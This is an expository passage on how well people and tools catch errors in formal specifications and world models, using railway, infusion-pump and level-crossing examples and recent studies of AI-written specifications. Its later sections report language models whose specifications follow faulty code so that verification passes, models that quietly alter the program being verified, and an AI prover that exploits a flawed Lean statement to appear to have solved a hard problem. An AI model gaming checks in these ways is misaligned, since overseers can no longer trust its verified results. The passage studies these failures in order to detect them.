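Researchers have proposed several mathematical principles for choosing and explaining examples. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested some of these principles on students learning Alloy and on paid workers recruited online.

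About 60 students modeled a system that frees computer memory once nothing refers to it. The system fails to free objects that refer to one another in a circle, because something still refers to each of them. The students looked at examples of this failure and had to write a constraint that forbade such circles. Thirty-five saw minimal examples, and 25 saw maximal ones, which contain as much as the scope permits.

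Most students gave up on the special output and switched back to ordinary Alloy (28 in the minimal group and 10 in the maximal group). Of those who stayed, only 3 of 7 in the minimal group and 2 of 15 in the maximal group found the right constraint. The minimal examples drew attention to objects that referred to themselves, the smallest possible cycle, and three students forbade only those. Five students in the maximal group made the same mistake, perhaps because self-references were also the easiest cycles to see in the larger pictures. The experiment shows that minimal examples can lead people to correct the example in front of them instead of the general fault, but it can't show that arbitrary examples work better, because no group used ordinary Alloy throughout. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports related crowdsourced experiments in which minimal counterexamples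 were helpful in some cases and harmful in others.

The team also compared two ways of explaining a result. An unsatisfiable core highlights formulas that together make something impossible, while provenance highlights the formulas responsible for one fact in one example. Nelson, Danas and colleagues (2017) introduced provenance to Alloy in *The Power of "Why" and "Why Not"*, because a single example shows what is possible but not what is necessary.

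| Participants and task | Correct with a core | Correct with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Students choosing a repair | 22 of 28 (79%) | 23 of 35 (66%) |
| Online workers, address book | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Online workers, grade book | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

The difference among students could easily be due to chance. However, six students with provenance chose a repair that broke another part of the specification, and nobody with a core did. Danas and colleagues suspect that the extra highlighting in the core made students think about the whole specification. The online workers did significantly better with provenance, but they read simpler specifications in English, and the results include only those who did well enough in training. In the address book task, provenance highlighted only the sentence that was the correct answer, but 46 percent still chose a different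 one.

These experiments concern the last step of a session, finding the cause of a surprise. The participants already knew that something was wrong, so the results do not show how well people recognize a bad example.

Dyer and colleagues asked online participants to work out the hidden rules from 12 examples, without seeing the specification. Participants then classified eight new examples as allowed or forbidden. The table compares people who saw 12 allowed examples, one at a time, with people who saw eight allowed and four forbidden ones.

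| Subject of the hidden rules | Correct, allowed examples only | Correct, with forbidden examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that sing while eating | 69% | 77% |
| Creatures that cook for their families | 69% | 84% |
| A spaceship's route | 72% | 76% |

Only the result for family cooking was statistically significant. Its rules had the same logic as the singing rules but used different names, so people may have drawn on what they know about families, such as that nobody is their own ancestor. Showing several allowed examples side by side made no noticeable difference. People scored worse on singing and better on the spaceship when they had a button that turned a forbidden example into a very similar allowed one, but only the singing result was significant.

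With a more complicated set of rules about a small town, participants did no better than chance, even though they saw examples that the rules forbade. An audit is easier in one respect, because experts know what they want and only have to compare each run with it. But the result is a reason not to treat an expert's approval of a dozen runs as approval of the rule behind them.

*Live Programming for Finite Model Finders* (Sullivan, 2023) says that even trained users get less from Alloy's examples than researchers expected. A recent user study found that people like to go through a broad set of examples, although researchers had long blamed the problem on the large number of them. Sullivan suspects that the examples are too far removed from the formulas that produce them, and proposes an editor in which people can explore a model's examples while they write it.

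### Use on railways

Siemens uses B to build control software for driverless metros. Its engineers prove the software correct once, for any track that satisfies certain assumptions, and then have to check that the data for each new line meets them. For example, the calculation of stopping distance assumes that no slope is steeper than 5 percent. *Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB*, by Falampin, Le-Dang and colleagues, describes how ProB replaced Atelier B, the prover that Siemens had used for these checks.

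For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, Atelier B could not settle 80 of about 300 properties. Checking them by hand took about a month of one person's time, while ProB needed 17 minutes. ProB reported four errors in the harder of two models. The university team running it at first suspected a bug in ProB, but the errors were real, and Siemens had already found them by hand without telling the team. On line 1 of the Paris Métro, ProB later found 28 failures among 9,018 checks of one version of the track data. In the software that supervises the line's trains, it found 12 failures among 2,024 checks in under five minutes, and engineers at Siemens confirmed them.

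In these projects ProB compared data with assumptions automatically, so they provide no evidence about experts watching a model run. They do show how a computer could detect error D. If the crossing's data gave the line speed as 70 m/s, a check against the assumed maximum of 40 m/s would fail. But ProB can't determine whether the data match the real track. According to railML's page on *ProB*, its other users include Alstom, CLEARSY and Thales, and it has a certificate for several kinds of data validation.

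ProB has also run a model alongside actual trains. *Using a Formal B Model at Runtime in a Demonstration*, by Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues, describes a demonstration of Hybrid Level 3, a European signaling concept, in which ProB executed the B model in real time without anyone translating it into a program first. The modeling work uncovered several dozen important issues in the concept's specification and led to changes in two later versions. The modelers used a model checker and custom drawings as well as animation, so these results can't be attributed to animation alone.

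### Use on infusion pumps

In *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*, Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues modeled nine commercial medical devices from six manufacturers and found 30 design issues that could cause user errors. They built each model from the device's source code if they had it, and otherwise by systematically pressing the device's buttons and recording what happened. They then used PVS to check each model against requirements, such as allowing users to undo an action.

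On one device, a nurse who typed 100.1 would enter 1,001, because the device ignored the decimal point without warning. On others, pressing "up" at the maximum value changed it to the minimum, and pressing "down" at the minimum changed it to the maximum. According to a manufacturer's 2014 safety notice, users had accidentally set an insulin pump to its maximum dose in this way, and one patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low.

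A clinician might see nothing wrong with a formula that returns the largest value after the smallest, but would surely object to a pump that did it. The study doesn't measure whether clinicians spot such errors more easily on a device, because formal analysis had identified the issues before clinicians discussed them using the simulated devices. Its evidence is about explaining errors to experts rather than experts finding them. CHI+MED's *Infusion pumps*, a page from the research project behind the study, reports that regulators and hospitals use the findings to raise awareness.

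### Blind spots and persuasive pictures

An expert can miss an error because nobody runs the scenario that would reveal it. People tend to test cases that fit what they already believe. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and proposed other triples to discover it. Many who suspected a rule about even numbers tried more even numbers. The rule was only that the numbers had to increase, and trying a triple such as 1, 2, 10 would have shown them that the numbers didn't have to be even.

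If the person modeling the crossing overlooked trains that are only partly on the road, they will not suggest a scenario with one, and an expert who learned about the crossing from them may not either. Scenarios should therefore also come from accident reports and from people who did not help build the model, such as train drivers and maintenance staff. Computer-generated runs also help, but they contain only what the model can represent, so a search of a model without pedestrians or broken sensors will not find scenarios that involve them.

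The display can also mislead people. Some of Dyer and colleagues' participants inferred rules from where objects happened to appear on the screen, including 30 of the 224 who studied the singing creatures. One concluded that creatures at the bottom could not sing to those at the top. In Danas and colleagues' experiment, Alloy drew two objects that referred to each other with a single double-headed arrow, which made the circular reference easy to overlook.

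A realistic picture may be even more persuasive. If `gate_down` means only that the controller has sent the command, the picture will show a closed gate even when the motor has failed. Displaying each signal's name and source next to the picture would at least let the engineer question whether `gate_down` means the gate is closed.

The animator must also be trusted, because it may interpret the model differently from the prover. Suppose a B model defines `sum(x, y)` as shorthand for `x + y`. Atelier B replaces the shorthand literally, so `2 * sum(1, 4)` becomes `2 * 1 + 4`, which is 6. The developers of the animator ProB thought this invited mistakes, so they made ProB calculate 2 × (1 + 4), which is 10. Falampin and colleagues note that the two tools differ in only a few such ways. Still, an expert could approve the behavior shown in ProB when the prover had verified a different one.

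Masci and colleagues checked their models for errors by generating sequences of button presses and trying them on the real devices. When a device responded differently from the model, they investigated whether the model had left something out or the device had a coding error. Few teams can test a model of a railway accident this way, and the method cannot be used for a system that does not exist yet.

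## Reviewing a model of the world

People can settle whether a specification is right by deciding what they want, but a world model makes factual claims, such as how long a gate takes to close, that can be false even if every reader agrees with them. Many of these claims are numbers, and a wrong number often looks as plausible as the right one. The worst faults are omissions. When a specification omits a requirement, the people who want the system can usually supply it when asked, but there may be nobody on the team who knows a fact missing from the world model.

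### Five kinds of error

The level crossing's world model describes the train, the sensor and the gate. It could be wrong in at least five ways.

The model is missing a variable for cars. If a car stops on the rails as the gate closes, the gate is down when the train arrives, so the rule `G(train_in → gate_down)` holds, but the train hits the car. The specification can't require the rails to be clear until the model includes something that could block them.

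*Bias Cascade* (2026) notes, in a review of simulated societies, that a simulation can produce the correct outcome through an incorrect mechanism. Error B, in which trains wait for the gate, is an example. On a line with a working controller, no train ever meets an open gate, so records of thousands of trains would fit the model perfectly.

Error D, the outdated speed limit, is a wrong number.

The model also allows too narrow a range of behavior. Its gate always closes within 10 seconds of a `lower` command, but a real gate can jam halfway. Simulations of people can have the same fault. According to *Bias Cascade*, answers from language models may match the human average but vary less than people's answers do.

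Finally, the modeler may draw the model's boundary too tightly. Suppose that every busy afternoon, the queue at the traffic lights 30 m down the road reaches back to the rails. A model that includes cars but ends at the crossing would leave out the lights and represent a car on the rails as one driver's rare mistake.

| Error | What an expert may see by reading | What needs data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | Something found at real crossings is absent | Whether it has contributed to accidents or near misses |
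| Wrong mechanism | Trains can't behave that way | What happens in situations that normal operation avoids |
| Wrong number | The value is outdated or absurd | The actual value |
| Range too narrow | Equipment or people can do other things | How often they do, and how extreme it gets |
| Boundary too tight | Something nearby affects the crossing | Whether outside events coincide with trouble on the rails |

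A signaling engineer may know nothing about the traffic lights, so a road engineer should read the model too.

### Structure before numbers

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) checks its simulation in four ways, following the simulation researcher Robert Sargent. Conceptual validation examines whether the model's theories and assumptions suit its purpose. Verification checks that the program implements them. Operational validation compares the program's output with the real system, and data validation examines the data used in the other three.

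Reviewers should begin with the concepts, because a model with the wrong structure can still fit the data once someone tunes its parameters. An epidemic model without vaccination might closely reproduce last year's cases but still be useless for planning a vaccination campaign. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026), in which language models write epidemic simulators, therefore uses two checks. One rejects impossible dynamics, such as negative rates. The other looks for missing mechanisms, including in models that fit the data well but can't represent the differences between scenarios.

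Before opening the model, experts can list everything they think could affect safety, and then compare the list with the model's variables to find omissions. An expert who starts with the model is likely to think only about the trains, sensors and gates already in it.

A model can leave out things that don't matter for its intended use, because simulation validation assesses accuracy relative to that use (*SIRIS*, 2026). *SIRIS* tests whether language models reading a simulator can judge if a limitation matters for a particular decision. The team should also decide in advance how accurate the model has to be. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* requires its simulation to get only the direction of each effect and the order of certain conditions right. This could be enough for comparing policies, but for the crossing the team needs a number of seconds.

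### Choosing which numbers to check

A large model may have thousands of numbers, and nobody can investigate them all. Sensitivity analysis means changing the numbers and recording how much the result changes. For the crossing, the result that matters is the safety margin, the time between the gate closing and the train arriving. If the sensor is L meters from the road, the train's top speed is v meters per second and the gate takes T seconds to close, the margin is L/v − T seconds. Here that is 600/40 − 10 = 5 seconds.

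Suppose that experts supply a worst plausible value for each number:

| Number | Value in the model | Value that removes the margin | Worst plausible value | Margin at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor distance | 600 m | 400 m | 599 m | 4.98 s |
| Top speed | 40 m/s | 60 m/s | 45 m/s | 3.3 s |
| Closing time | 10 s | 15 s | 14 s, in frost | 1.0 s |

The closing time deserves the most attention. A 10 percent error in the distance would cause a greater loss of time than a 10 percent error in either of the other numbers, but surveyors can measure the distance to within a meter. Reviewers should therefore rank numbers by the effect of their plausible errors rather than the effect of equal percentage errors.

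Reviewers should also change several numbers at once. The crossing is safe if the train travels at 45 m/s or if the gate takes 14 seconds to close, but if both happen, the train arrives 0.7 seconds before the gate has closed.

The method depends on the experts' ranges and can't reveal a variable that the model lacks, but it can sometimes point to a wrong mechanism. For example, with error B in the model, the proof succeeds at any speed and sensor distance because the train always waits.

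### Testing against data the modeler did not use

A model can fit the data used to build it because someone adjusted it until it did. A fairer test uses held-out data, which the modeler did not use to build or adjust the model. For the crossing, this could be the closing times recorded the following winter.

Even a large sample can miss a rare event. If the gate jams on average once in 1,000 closings, a record of 1,000 closings has a 37 percent chance of containing no jam. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 closings.

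Rare events matter most when the system being verified seeks them out. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied programs that a language model had written to represent the rules of games. To pass, a program had to predict every move correctly in a sample of random games. One game had a tie-break rule that decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. The instructions omitted this rule, and a program without it passed with 100 percent accuracy when the sample contained no games decided by the rule.

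Aguilar Martín measured how much the missing rule weakened play by using a hand-altered model that played like the incomplete program. A player that planned with this model won 40.4 percent of 4,800 games against one with the correct rules, compared with 49.5 percent when both had the correct rules. Giving the language model more example moves did not lead it to discover the rule. The gap did not appear in small games with complete instructions, so the result applies to programs with missing rules, not to all programs of this kind.

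In a second game, built by hand for the purpose, a faulty model passed a test on 2,000 random games with no mismatches, but planning with it lost every game. The test rejected the model when one of the random games was replaced with a game played by a competent planner. This suggests that testers should include runs in which the AI system itself, or someone trying to cause an accident, chooses the actions. Data from ordinary operation may never include the states that a capable system would bring about.

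Sometimes there is no real system to observe. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* has none, so it relies mainly on exploring its simulation's behavior and comparing the simulation with other models. This is weaker evidence than observing a real system, since two models can share a mistake.

### Where the model stops applying

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to represent the conditions under which it applies and how uncertain its parts are. They also want people to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts while the system runs. The system itself can change the conditions it runs in. For example, a self-driving car's test record may become unreliable if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

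The 60 m/s limit in the crossing's register of assumptions is a condition of this kind. Warning that a train has exceeded the limit helps only if the warning comes early enough. A train at 70 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2,450 m to stop, so a speed check at the existing sensor, 600 m from the road, would be too late.

### Human behavior as a list of possibilities

A model that includes cars must also account for their drivers, who are much harder to predict than gates. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a highly accurate model of human behavior could be readable, and note that it would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They concede that there may be a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

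Their answer is nondeterminism, which means listing the ways people might behave, without probabilities, and checking the system against each one. The function ψ(π, m_h) scores the safety of policy π in m_h, the world model in which people behave in way h, and higher scores are safer. The guarantee is the lowest score for any h in H, the set of listed behaviors.

At the crossing, H might contain three behaviors: a driver stops at the gate, drives through as it closes, or stalls on the rails. An auditor then has to judge only whether the list leaves anything out, not how often drivers stall. A domain expert can do this much more easily than decide whether a probability should be 0.0001 or 0.0003, though the expert still has to notice what is missing.

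The drawback is that the system must cope with the worst behavior on the list, however rare. If a car stalls just as a train at full speed passes the sensor, the train can't stop in time. No gate controller can prevent the collision, so the proof fails. The railway could add an obstacle detector and warn trains earlier. A modeler under pressure could instead delete "stalls on the rails" from the list, and the proof would succeed because the range of behavior was again too narrow. Reviewers should therefore ask what modelers removed from the list, and why.

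A compromise is to keep the behavior but cap its probability, for example at one driver in 100,000. The framework allows this because each behavior in the set can be random, but someone then has to justify the cap with data.

Simulating people in detail with language models would not remove the difficulty. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that matching aggregate human data is not enough to validate such simulations, and that audits should examine their mechanisms.

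### How errors weaken a guarantee over time

One possible objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world. The point about dangerous plans is reasonable, but it shows at most that an accurate model could exist, and people might still be unable to read it.

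Their bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, shows how uncertainty about the model weakens a guarantee. A proof covers a run for as long as the model is right. If the model has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.905 after 1,000 steps and 0.368 after 10,000.

How quickly the guarantee weakens in practice depends on the length of a step. If a step is one train, and 100 trains pass each day, the guarantee falls to 0.368 in 100 days. If a step is one second, it falls that far in less than three hours. Anyone who states ε must therefore also state the length of a step.

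Keeping the guarantee at 0.99 for 10,000 trains requires an ε of about one in a million. The railway would have to watch about 3 million trains without finding an error in the model to establish that by observation alone with 95 percent confidence, which would take 82 years at 100 trains a day. For small values of ε, the evidence has to come mostly from understanding how the parts work.

The bound is a minimum, because an error in the model doesn't always cause an accident. It suits risks that accumulate with each train, such as a jammed gate, better than doubt about a fixed fact. A 1 percent chance that the model has the wrong sensor distance lowers the guarantee to 0.99 once, however many trains pass.

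### World models written by language models

Language models can now write world models as programs, which saves labor and produces text that people can inspect. The programs also behave consistently. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn written rules into code for three small simulated worlds. The code was exactly right in all 24 test runs of 20 steps each. When the language model instead predicted each step directly, errors accumulated and none of the 24 runs was right throughout.

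Schwoebel and colleagues' acceptance test checks that a program runs and respects stated invariants, but not that its rules are correct. With a weaker language model, the test accepted every program, though none got every branch of the rules right. They also warn that a world with subtly wrong declared rules becomes a "confidently-wrong teacher" for any AI system trained on it.

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, examined 410 world models generated by five language models. For nine simple games, they compared the generated models with ones written by people. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the human model exactly. Average agreement was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and added structure.

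In the games, the language models mostly added things. Claude Opus 5 invented bid amounts that one game's instructions had ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states. In open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out, reproducing only 21 to 38 percent of the expected structure. Only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11 valid models of these situations gave anyone a choice between actions, compared with all 11 of Claude Opus 5's. A model in which nobody has a choice allows too narrow a range of behavior for almost any safety question about people.

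These figures can't be read as error rates, because the comparison penalizes harmless differences, such as splitting one state into two, and an open-ended situation may have several good models. Djaffal and colleagues have not yet had people judge the results. But their automatic checklist of required content passed all 135 game models, so a checklist like this can't replace a comparison of structure.

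Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, had language models infer programs from records of text-based games and tasks, and repair them using held-out records. Of the errors that remained in one set of programs, 53 percent concerned the wording of the predicted text and 28 percent concerned what an action does. Adding a memory of exact phrases made the predictions more accurate, but agents that used them succeeded in 72.9 percent of tasks instead of 76.4. A good match with recorded observations therefore does not show that a model is suitable for making decisions.

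Bai and colleagues warn that such a program "can look interpretable while still encoding wrong rules", and acknowledge that they have no user studies to support their claims of interpretability. One of their published programs contains a wrong rule of this kind. It describes a room by how many steps each object is in front of the agent. The code for "move forward" leaves these distances unchanged, with a comment that movement doesn't change object positions. That would be correct for positions on a map, but an object three steps ahead should be two steps ahead after the agent moves. A reader could easily accept the comment and miss the error, but running the program for a single step would reveal it.

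## How often AI-written specifications are wrong and whether people notice

Language models also write specifications, which, like the world models they write, can compile or even pass verification and still be wrong. Most measurements are of contracts, the preconditions and postconditions of small programs. A generated contract is faithful if it permits exactly the behavior that its informal source permits. Researchers can't check this directly because the source is informal, so they rely on test cases, a reference specification or their own judgment.

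### Specifications that follow faulty code

Suppose the crossing's controller has a bug that lowers the gate a minute late. An engineer gives a language model the code and the requirement that the gate be down whenever a train is on the road, and asks for a formal specification. A faithful specification would make verification fail and reveal the bug. But the model might write `G(train_in → F gate_down)`, which matches what the code does, and the faulty controller would pass verification.

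*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written specifications are wrong. It used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each received the programs and their requirements without being told which programs were correct. The models wrote specifications in ACSL, a contract language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the programs met them.

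A faithful specification of a faulty program should fail verification, but so can an unfaithful one. The team therefore also ran each program on up to 40 test cases and recorded which outputs its specification accepted. They sorted the specifications for faulty programs into four main groups:

- faithful, if verification failed and the specification accepted less than 60 percent of the program's wrong outputs;
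- wrong, if verification failed but the specification accepted at least 60 percent of them;
- misled, if verification passed because the specification followed the faulty code;
- weak, if verification passed because the specification allowed too much.

| Specifications for 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 235 (26%) | 222 (25%) | 219 (24%) |
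| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not valid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a faithful specification. Even that figure may be too high, because the test for "faithful" did not check whether a specification also rejected correct outputs, so one that rejected everything could pass. However, some of GPT-5.5's many unclassified specifications may have been faithful but too complicated for the team's tools. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off, which probably lowered their scores. When people classified 150 of the specifications by hand, their agreement with the automatic method was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51 to 0.57 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

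Misled and weak specifications are the most dangerous because they let the verifier approve a faulty program. They made up 5 percent of GPT-5.5's valid specifications, 17 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's and 13 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. More than half were misled.

These rates are low partly because most proofs fail. For programs without branches or loops, which are easy to verify, 13 percent of GPT-5.5's valid specifications and 43 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's let a faulty program pass. For programs with nested loops, none of GPT-5.5's specifications let a faulty program pass, but only 5 of its 112 valid specifications for correct programs passed. The specifications in the "wrong" group also accepted most of their programs' wrong outputs. As provers improve, more specifications like these could pass.

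A high rate of successful verification can be a sign that the specifications copy the code. For the 500 correct programs, 23 percent of specifications passed when the models were given only the code, 18 percent when they were given the code and the requirement, and 9 percent when they were given the requirement and only the first line of the function. One requirement described a figure that grows by a ring of cells at each step. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the proof succeeded immediately. Given the requirement as well, it defined the figure step by step, as the requirement did, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula matched. The second specification would have exposed a mistake in the formula, whereas the first would have repeated it.

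### Contracts written from English descriptions

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which date from 2024 and early 2025. VeriFast is a verifier for programs that manage computer memory directly. The models had to add everything needed to verify 303 C functions. They received the intended behavior in English, as a basic formal contract, or as a more complete formal contract. Only 31 percent of the 2,727 results verified.

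At least two researchers compared each contract in the output with the description in the input. Here "faithful" means that the two were equivalent.

| Input | Equivalent | Stricter | Weaker | Otherwise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Basic formal contract | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| More complete formal contract | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |

The models weakened 13 percent of the contracts they wrote from English, but almost none of those they received in formal notation. The main risk was therefore in translating from English, and people also had trouble judging those translations. The researchers initially disagreed on more than 275 of the contracts written from English, which they attribute to ambiguity in the descriptions. Their overall agreement on contracts was only fair (kappa of 0.38), so the 13 percent is a rough estimate.

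In 9 percent of the results, the model changed the program itself. Most of these changes caused compiler errors, but 102 slightly altered the program's behavior, for example by adding or deleting an `if` statement. A proof about the altered program doesn't apply to the original, so a reviewer who reads only the contract can miss the problem.

A contract can also accurately translate a description that leaves out important requirements. One function in the study adds a number to the end of a list, but its description requires only that the function receive a list without loops and return one. A function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy both this description and a perfect translation of it.

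### Results for newer models in Lean

Models from 2026 do better at some of these tasks. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing Lean specifications for 300 programming problems. A specification succeeded if it compiled, gave the right verdict on test cases, and passed a faithfulness check by other language models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on the first attempt 58 percent of the time, Kimi K3 44 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 30 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 14 percent. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task reached 66 percent.

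Besides unfaithful specifications, the failures include some that did not compile and others that restated an algorithm instead of defining what makes an answer correct. The models also had to follow an unusual format that required two versions of the postcondition, one for people and proofs and one that a computer can run.

The team also used Verina, an older set of 189 problems with reference specifications written by experts. On this set, a specification counts as faithful if it accepts and rejects the same test cases as the reference. Claude Opus 5 produced a faithful specification on the first attempt 78 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 42 percent of the time. When the prompt included test cases, Claude Opus 5's score rose to 86 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 85 percent. The test cases may have resolved ambiguities in the problem descriptions, but they may also have revealed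 what the evaluation would check.

The error rate among specifications that pass every automatic check is more useful for an audit. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 such specifications, all from models the team had trained, and found errors in 10. Each of the 10 omitted a condition on the input. This is one of the safer mistakes, because a program that works for too wide a range of inputs also works for the intended ones. The omission can still waste effort, because a correct program may fail verification on an input that never occurs.

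The 300 test problems provide a second estimate. Kimi K3 wrote their reference specifications and programs, which passed tests and checks by AI judges. One of the researchers then read them all and found errors in 21 problems, and a later attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. In nine of the 21, the specification itself was wrong, even though the team had proved that its two versions of the postcondition agreed. Both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so comparing them could not reveal it.

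Between 3 and 10 percent of these specifications were therefore wrong after passing the automatic checks. The true rates could be higher because the reviewers may have missed errors. Error rates could also be higher for safety requirements, since contest problems come with precise descriptions and known answers.

### Errors in formalizations that people wrote

People also make mistakes when they translate mathematics into formal language. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal, which people formalized in Lean and then reviewed. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search each file for errors. In 11 of the 50 theorems (22 percent), the models found formalization mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. In another seven, they found that the published paper had omitted an assumption, usually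 a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team checked these findings and corrected the statements before releasing them.

Larger collections need many corrections too. On October 2, 2026, FormalConjectures, a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of misformalizations. The error rate cannot be calculated from these counts, because one correction can cover several statements and one statement can need several corrections.

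Reference specifications for programs can be worse. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that an audit by AI agents flagged 80 of 161 reference specifications in a Lean benchmark at least once, though some flags may be false alarms. Lean features that can mislead a writer affected 48 of the 80, and 21 specifications reflected a misreading of the problem.

One such trap is subtraction. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 3 − 5 is 0. The claim that some number n satisfies n − 1 = n is false in ordinary arithmetic, but it is true for Lean's natural numbers because n = 0 satisfies it. An AI prover given a statement with this flaw can find the trivial solution, and the proof checker will accept it. The prover will then appear to have solved a hard problem when it has solved a much easier, unintended one.

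This matters more now that AI systems can prove difficult theorems. By October 2, 2026, the most successful entry had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. Nobody has reported another misformalization in that set since its release. This is mildly reassuring because people working on a proof have a reason to examine the statement closely.

Experts also have difficulty specifying software correctly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recounts that the seL4 developers had to revise their formal specification many times before it matched the behavior they intended. So an error in an AI-written specification doesn't by itself show that a person would have done better. The figures for people and models don't show which are more accurate, because the people formalized research mathematics while the models mostly specified short programs.

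### Whether programmers notice wrong assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people notice errors. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition holds. In this study, each assertion stated a postcondition, which is a condition that should hold when a function finishes. The 86 participants knew Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each saw ten short functions with a description and an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct and 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

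Participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Programming experience and experience with assertions did not predict accuracy. People who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

The hardest example was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The incorrect assertion kept repeats from the first list, so it required [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of participants noticed the error, although 92 percent recognized the correct assertion for the same function. If three people each had an independent 10 percent chance of noticing the error, all three would miss it 73 percent of the time.

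The pattern reversed for another function, which checks whether parentheses match. Participants recognized the incorrect assertion 82 percent of the time but the correct one only 18 percent. So although people tend on average to accept what they read, as Siu and colleagues also observed, they can do the opposite for a particular specification.

Most of the assertions came with an English comment explaining them. The comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. People did worse with comments that left out part of the assertion's meaning than with exact ones. They were right 54 percent of the time with these incomplete comments and 63 percent with no comment, although Kaufman and colleagues treat that difference as anecdotal. People were still significantly more confident with incomplete comments than with none. An auditor who reads a model's English summary beside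 its formula may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The experiment is less informative about weak specifications, which are a greater danger to safety. An assertion counted as incorrect only if it rejected some correct result, so one that accepted every result would have counted as correct. Participants separately rated how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of artificial bugs the assertion could catch, so participants had only a slight sense of which assertions were weak.

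Ten more programmers explained their reasoning aloud while judging five assertions each. They often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, which worked well when both had the same parts. For example, one noticed that an assertion didn't require all the numbers to be integers. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong judgments.

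The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now very old models, so the experiment doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes. Its results about readers are less likely to be out of date. If people did equally well on 100 specifications of which 10 were wrong, they would accept about 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so 7 percent of the accepted specifications would still be wrong. The review would remove half of the errors but also reject about 23 correct specifications.

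### Whether people should find errors and models repair them

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people identify errors in the specifications and language models correct them. The study used business questions, such as what happens to sales if advertising rises by 15 percent. A language model translated each question into a specification with named fields for the goal, the constraints and the part of the data to use. A program then turned the specification into an interactive chart.

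GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 1,215 specifications, and two people compared each with the intended meaning. Only 52 percent were correct. Of the 578 incorrect ones, 520 still produced a working chart. One specification was meant to show the five variables that best predicted an outcome, but it set the number of variables to −5, so the chart ranked the five worst. Another was meant to show what would happen if a score rose by 0.5, but it set the score to 0.5.

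When asked whether a specification contained any error, the models agreed with the majority of three human annotators 64 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.22. They were also poor at naming the kind of error and flagged far more errors than people did. But when people identified the error and the model received instructions and examples for that kind, the number of incorrect specifications fell from 578 to 238, raising the share of correct ones to 80 percent. Some repairs introduced new errors, for instance by replacing a filter with a different field that changed the analysis.

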